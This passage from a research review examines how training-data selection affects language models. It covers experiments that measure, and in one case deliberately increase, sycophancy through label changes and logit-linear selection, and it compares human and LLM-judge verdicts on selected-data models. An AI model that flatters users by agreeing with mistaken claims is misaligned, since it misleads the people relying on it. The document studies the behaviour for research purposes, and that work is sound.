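A few experiments have used selection to target sycophancy directly. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and changed 4.2% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. Influence functions ranked a changed label as more suspicious than an unchanged one 71% of the time, compared with 80% when the changes favoured longer responses. Reversing the most suspicious labels made a reward model more accurate on a set of less sycophantic answers, but they had also used that set to choose which labels to reverse. Min and colleagues did not train an assistant with the improved reward model.

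Blank and colleagues tested trained assistants. They first tried to identify and remove the OLMo 3 pairs that contributed most to sycophancy, by comparing each pair's effect on the model's activations with the overall change during DPO. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after removing only 30,000.

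They then tried to increase sycophancy with a method called logit-linear selection. It measures how much a system prompt s describing the target behaviour changes the log-probability of each response:

$$w=\frac{\Delta(x,y_w)-\Delta(x,y_l)}{|y_w|+|y_l|},\qquad \Delta(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The denominator is the combined length of the two responses. A pair has a high score w if the prompt makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. On the OLMo 3 pairs written by the two Qwen models, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced about the same sycophancy as training on 25,000 random ones. The difference was still less than 3 points under the more aggressive training settings from the original work on the method. On Tulu2.5, an ordinary preference dataset, however, the selected pairs produced a more sycophantic model than random pairs.

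So selection can increase sycophancy, at least when it is designed to. It can do little if the signal is spread evenly over the data, as it seems to be when the same two models wrote every pair.

In an experiment in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), training a small model on synthetic examples with correct target answers lowered its sycophancy rate from 24% to 1% on 100 test items. Those examples were made to reduce sycophancy, so the result does not show whether a general quality filter would have the same effect.

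### Testing a general selection method

None of the evaluations of AlpaGasus, Cherry, DEITA and BeeS described above measured sycophancy, and a brief search found no other study that tested whether a general selection method affects it. The claim that selecting for quality makes models more sycophantic is therefore untested.

Selection could plausibly favour sycophantic answers because UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different ability. Rules that keep large reward margins may favour pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen response and a weak model wrote the rejected one. Blank and colleagues found that stronger models are often more sycophantic, so such a rule could increase ln(s_C/s_R) without favouring visibly sycophantic text. Suppose the average sycophancy rates are 10% for the models behind the chosen responses and 8% for those behind the rejected ones, and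 selection changes them to 12% and 5%. The log-ratio then rises from 0.22 to 0.88. Researchers could check for such a change before training if the dataset records which model wrote each response.

A full test would train copies of one model on the selected data, on the full data and on several random subsets of the same size as the selected data, some of them length-matched. The random subsets are needed because using less data can reduce sycophancy by itself. For OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 random pairs to match the DPO checkpoint's sycophancy. A model trained on 6,000 selected pairs might therefore look less sycophantic than the full-data model even if the selection rule favoured sycophantic answers.

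The researchers would run this once with instruction data and once with preference pairs, and measure sycophancy before and after each stage. The tests should cover factual answers under pressure, opinions and personal advice, since results on one kind of question do not predict results on the others. They should also include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. With 1,000 questions and a sycophancy rate near 30%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points. An effect as small as the 4.2-point average in the checkpoint study would be barely detectable, so each condition would need several training runs.

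An LLM judge and informed human raters would then compare the models' answers to test whether sycophancy contributes to the selection gain, with separate results for prompts in which the user is mistaken. If the judge preferred the selected-data model mainly on those prompts and the human raters did not, the gain on those prompts would be judge bias.

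## Whether the gains hold when people are the judges

Several groups have asked people to compare a model trained on selected data with a rival. If people prefer the same model as the LLM judge, the gain is not just a product of biases specific to LLM judges. It may still come from a preference that people and LLM judges share, such as one for detail.

Two of the methods tested in this way are new here. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, choose the examples that a model is slow to learn. They measure the model's perplexity on each example, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. If P_i is the perplexity after i passes through the data, the learning percentage after the first of n passes is

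$$\mathcal{LP}=\frac{P_0-P_1}{P_0-P_n}$$

If an example's perplexity starts at 20, falls to 8 after the first pass of training and ends at 5, its learning percentage is 0.8 and the example is easy. If the first pass only lowers it to 15, the percentage is 0.33. Mekala and colleagues group similar examples into clusters and keep those with the lowest percentages in each. Another version of the score needs only one pass of training because it divides by the starting perplexity, P_0, instead of the total drop.

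The other method filters preference pairs. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) have the model write a response to every prompt before each pass of DPO. If a reward model scores that response above the chosen one, they drop the pair. They reason that a bad chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one, because making a bad response more likely takes probability away from all the good ones, while a model that avoids one good response can still write many others.

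### The human votes

The table lists the results, with wins and losses counted for the selected-data model. The last column gives the p-value of a sign test, which is the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the wins and losses, ignoring ties.

| Selected data | Raters | Prompts | Opponent trained on | Won / tied / lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, 18% of Alpaca | 3 | 160 | Full Alpaca | 63 / 64 / 33 | 0.003 |
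| Cherry, 5% of Alpaca | 3 | 100 | Full Alpaca | 49 / 25 / 26 | 0.01 |
| Cherry, 5% of Alpaca | 3 | 100 | Random 5% | 58 / 23 / 19 | under 0.0001 |
| Cherry, 10% of WizardLM | 3 | 100 | Full WizardLM | 37 / 32 / 31 | 0.54 |
| Longest 1,000 of Alpaca | not stated | 100 | Full Alpaca | 71.0% of 425 votes | – |
| Learning percentage, 5% of Alpaca | 10 | their own | Full Alpaca | 58 / 42 / 50 | 0.50 |
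| Filtered DPO, helpfulness | 2 | 50 | Unfiltered pairs | 66% preferred | – |
| Filtered DPO, harmlessness | 2 | 50 | Unfiltered pairs | 60% preferred | – |

For AlpaGasus and Cherry, each result is the majority verdict of the three raters. The counts for learning percentage add up to 150, although the paper gives a total of 151.

People clearly preferred responses from models trained on the AlpaGasus and Cherry selections to those from models trained on the full Alpaca data. A sign test on the 425 votes in the comparison that tested selecting the longest responses would be misleading, because several people voted on the same prompt and the treatment of ties is unclear. But even if those votes were equivalent to only 100 independent votes, 71% would be about four standard errors above an even split. The other two comparisons with full instruction data, for Cherry on WizardLM and for learning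 percentage, are compatible with no preference.

Cherry is the only method in the table for which people compared the resulting model with one trained on a random subset. For AlpaGasus, that comparison used GPT-4 and objective benchmarks, and for learning percentage it used GPT-3.5. The human votes on these two methods therefore cannot separate the effect of choosing good examples from the effect of training on fewer. In the human evaluation of selecting the longest responses, the two models also had different training settings.

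The developers of each method ran its human study, so none is an independent replication. The papers on AlpaGasus and Cherry also share two authors. Blinding the raters, as Mekala and colleagues did, prevents some bias, but developers still choose the prompts, the model to compare against and which results to publish.

The studies are also small. With 100 untied comparisons, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 64 to 36. The same chance of detecting a 55 to 45 split would take nearly 800. So the two inconclusive results do not show that selection had no effect, and studies of this size could not confirm the gains of a few points that many papers report. The p-values account only for chance in the votes and the choice of prompts, not for the different results that training the same models again could give.

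### Comparison with the LLM judges

An LLM judge has also evaluated some of these models. In the next table, a tie is worth half a win where the counts allow it. AlpacaEval compares each model with a common opponent rather than with its rival, so the judge's figure for Cherry is predicted from the two AlpacaEval win rates using the Bradley–Terry model.

| Comparison with the full data | People | LLM judge |
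|---|---|---|
| Cherry, Alpaca | 61.5% | 60% (GPT-4, predicted) |
| Cherry, WizardLM | 53.0% | 49% (GPT-4, predicted) |
| Longest 1,000, Alpaca | 71.0% | 79% (GPT-4, direct) |
| Learning percentage, Alpaca | 52.7% | 58–60% (GPT-3.5, direct) |

For Cherry, human judges and AlpacaEval both found a clear gain on Alpaca and little or none on WizardLM. This was the original AlpacaEval, which does not control for length, but it does not seem to have exaggerated the gain. However, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred the WizardLM model trained on selected data when it compared the two WizardLM models directly. The human votes, at 37 to 31, neither confirm nor refute that.

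People favored the model trained on slowly learned examples less strongly than GPT-3.5 did. Mekala and colleagues report that people rated it better than or equal to the full-data model in 66.2% of cases. By the same measure, the full-data model was better or equal in about 61%. With ties counted as half a win, the selected-data model's win rate among human judges was 52.7%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 59%, so the difference from GPT-3.5's result could be due to chance. The comparison is also inexact because people judged a model trained on 5% of the data, while GPT-3.5 judged models trained on 3% and 10%.

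Length may explain part of the difference. Responses in the 1% of Alpaca with the lowest learning percentages averaged 547 characters, compared with 270 in the full dataset. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge that rewarded padding in both answers. If the selected data made the model wordier, GPT-3.5 may have overrated it, but Mekala and colleagues did not test this with a length-controlled comparison.

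Their human study also does not test the claim in their title, that a smaller model can choose training data for a larger one. People compared versions of Llama-2-7B, and the version trained on selected data used examples that Llama-2-7B itself had ranked. In other experiments, a model with 350 million parameters chose data for one with 13 billion.

The human vote for the longest responses agrees more with GPT-4's direct comparison than with AlpacaEval 2.0. The AlpacaEval win rates of 3.16% and 2.74% imply that the longest-response model would win only about 54% of direct comparisons, though this estimate is rough because both models lost nearly every comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. Still, the 71% preference among people told to ignore length suggests that users would notice some difference between the two models' answers.

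For AlpaGasus, people compared the 13-billion-parameter models. The model trained on selected data won 59% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 also preferred it on all four test sets, so the human and GPT-4 judgments agree on the direction of the gain.

### What Cherry's raters rejected

Li and colleagues had people compare Cherry with the random subset and with three other ways of choosing 5% of Alpaca. The results for these three show more about the raters' preferences than the main comparison does. The benchmark column is the average score on four tests with known answers (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA). Cherry's average was 52.06.

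| Cherry's opponent | Cherry won / tied / lost | Opponent's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 49 / 25 / 26 | 50.21 |
| Random 5% | 58 / 23 / 19 | 50.61 |
| Diverse 5% | 61 / 21 / 18 | 49.48 |
| Highest-loss 5% | 76 / 15 / 9 | 47.51 |
| Lowest-IFD 5% | 87 / 8 / 5 | 50.77 |

The model trained on the lowest-IFD examples did worst with human judges, although it had the best benchmark average of the five opponents. This is probably because of the kind of task it learned from. In the 5% of Alpaca with the lowest IFD scores, the most common request is to rewrite a sentence, and others ask the model to edit or classify one. One example asks what emotion a tweet expresses, and the whole response is "Frustration". The 5% with the highest scores contain many requests to write stories, generate lists and explain concepts.

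A model trained mostly on short corrections will probably give short answers to everything. Raters were right to reject those answers when the prompt asked for a story or an explanation. But the votes for Cherry may also partly reflect a preference for longer answers, which many LLM judges of the time shared. The raters were instructed only to choose between a win, a tie and a loss. Without the lengths of the models' answers, nobody can tell how much of the preference for Cherry over random data comes from length.

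People also seem to have preferred the full dataset to the random subset, since Cherry beat the random subset by a wider margin. ChatGPT rated the full dataset higher too when it compared the two. The random subset has a slightly higher benchmark average, though, at 50.61 against 50.21. Human votes, like LLM judgments, can therefore conflict with objective tests about whether a random subset is a strong baseline.

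### Human votes on selected preference pairs

The human study of filtered DPO used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Two raters, who did not know which model wrote each response, preferred the filtered model in 66% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the harmlessness comparisons. If each percentage is based on 50 verdicts without ties, the sign-test p-values are 0.03 and 0.20. Combined, the results would be 63 wins out of 100, with a p-value of about 0.01.

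This is reasonable evidence that people can notice the benefit of filtering pairs, though the conditions favoured the filter. The training data included both the original dataset's responses and ones generated by the instruction-tuned starting model, so the quality of the chosen responses varied. The benefit may be smaller on a dataset with consistently good chosen responses. Also, the competing model was trained on unfiltered pairs rather than on a random subset the same size as the filtered set.

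Morimura and colleagues select pairs by the quality of the chosen response, not by how much better it is than the rejected one, so their result does not show whether people would also prefer models trained on pairs with large margins, as in BeeS, or with small ones. Both rules have improved AlpacaEval scores, but those scores come from GPT judges. Human votes would be especially useful here because the two rules contradict each other.

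A "win rate" in this literature may come from a reward model rather than a person or an LLM judge. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which also filters preference pairs before DPO, defines the win rate as the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model above its base model. This measures improvement on whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include length and formatting.

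### When people approve of weaker models

People can also be wrong about which model is better. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which Zhao and colleagues discuss, studied models trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. Human raters and LLM judges rated these models' answers nearly as highly as ChatGPT's own. But on benchmarks with known answers, the models scored no better than the base model, and sometimes worse. The raters did not notice that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

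This matters for data selection because Alpaca is also imitation data, written by text-davinci-003. Training on a selected part of it can change how a model answers, but can hardly give it new knowledge. If raters can overlook the gap between ChatGPT and a much weaker imitator, they could easily miss a small difference in accuracy between two versions of the same base model.

The selection studies show strong human preferences alongside small differences in test scores. People chose the model trained on the longest responses 71% of the time, but it averaged only 0.8 points more than the model trained on the full data on four factual tests. Chen and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus gained less than 0.6 points on three benchmarks and lost 1.8 points on MMLU.

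Zhao and colleagues take their results as evidence that instruction tuning can improve both human preference and factual scores if the data are well chosen. Their rewritten dataset supports this more strongly, but the human raters judged the model trained on the original responses. Raters can also have good reason to prefer its answers even if it has gained no knowledge, because a clear, complete explanation is more useful than a vague one based on the same facts. Their preference is therefore not evidence that the facts are right.

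### A case where the judges disagree

Two LLM judges can also rank the same methods differently, and people can disagree with both. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training four small models in English and Chinese. Its own method, also called PolyAlign, is a training method rather than a selection rule. It sorts the data into groups by language, type of conversation and response length, then gives each group equal weight during instruction tuning (Bucket-SFT). A further stage, HDPO, adds a penalty to DPO for responses unlike the human ones in the same group.

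For the Chinese version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, HDPO came last of five methods when Qwen3-30B was the judge, with 59.8 points out of 100, but first when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge, with 83.3. With only one of these judges, the conclusion about HDPO would have depended on which one was used.

The human raters scored 100 responses per method in each language, 25 from each of the four models. The table gives the Chinese results, with the LLM-judge and F1 scores averaged over the four models. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

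| Training method | People (1–5) | Qwen judge (0–100) | Llama judge (0–100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.70 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 4.47 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 3.18 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 0.19 |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.73 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 0.44 |
| HDPO | 4.79 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 0.48 |

Human raters ranked HDPO first, while both LLM judges ranked it third, well below the two kinds of instruction tuning. The disagreement is largest for Qwen2.5-3B, whose HDPO version got 51.6 and 58.0 points from the judges. HDPO's average human score across the four models was 4.79 out of 5, so the raters must have given this model at least 4.16 on average, even if they gave the other three a perfect 5. The judges' scores convert to about 3.1 and 3.3 on the same 1–5 scale.

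Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that LLM judges give higher scores to answers that resemble a single reference or a familiar assistant style. That could explain the judges' low scores for HDPO, which trains models to answer as people do in each setting. The judges may also have scored a different sample of responses than the human raters did, and the judges' rubric covered more qualities, including safety and response length.

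The F1 scores rank the five methods in the same order as the human raters did, which gives the human result some support. But F1 is higher for answers that resemble the reference, and the raters' scores also included a rating for agreement with the reference. HDPO trains directly towards human responses like the reference, so both measures may give it an advantage.

In English, people again ranked HDPO first and DPO last, below the original model, but both LLM judges scored DPO well above the original, by about 10 and 13 points on average. Human raters therefore don't just score more generously than LLM judges. They can also rank models differently, so replacing them with a judge could reverse a conclusion about preference training.

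On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rater's overall score was 0.83 in English and 0.79 in Chinese. This shows that the raters applied similar standards, but they could all have overlooked the same factual error. Sai Teja and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring methods, such as HDPO's 4.79 and Bucket-SFT's 4.73.

### Instructions, experts and fact-checking

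The studies asked their raters for different things. Chen and colleagues listed relevance, completeness, coherence and accuracy as criteria, and told raters to pick a winner only if one answer was "significantly better". That wording may explain why 40% of the comparisons were ties. Asking about completeness also favors more detailed answers. Mekala and colleagues let ten students write their own prompts and asked which response they preferred. This is closer to ordinary use, but each student may have had a different idea of a good answer.

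Zhao and colleagues gave the strictest instructions, telling raters to consider only relevance and helpfulness and to disregard length and an engaging tone. People may not find this much easier than LLM judges, which hardly changed their verdicts when told to ignore length. Researchers could test the instruction by giving it to a random half of the raters. If both halves had the same preference, either length did not matter or the instruction did not work. To tell which, researchers would also need some pairs in which one answer is longer only because of padding.

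Even a rater who follows the instruction may find it hard to apply. In one example from Zhao and colleagues' study, the prompt asks for a slide to introduce Cantonese. One response is a paragraph on what the slide explains, including the number of speakers and where the language is dominant. The other briefly describes a title, a map and a blue background. The first is longer because it contains more information, and a rater can ignore its length without ignoring that information. The instruction also doesn't help a rater decide whether the stated figure of 55 million speakers is correct.

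Experts can catch errors that other raters would miss, particularly in medicine, law or programming. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study were less reliable on harder misconceptions. But studies with expert raters still need to control for length, since the experts on ResearchQA favoured longer answers even more than the LLM judges did, though perhaps for good reasons.

Fact-checking can also reveal errors that both models make, which comparing their answers cannot. Mekala and colleagues illustrate their voting page with a question about famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. The two models named the same six people in almost the same words, including Laurence Olivier, whose career began on the English stage. A tie is the right verdict even though both answers contain this error. Two models trained from the same base will often share such mistakes, so researchers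 who want to know whether selection affects accuracy would have to check each answer separately against reliable sources and report the error rates alongside the votes.
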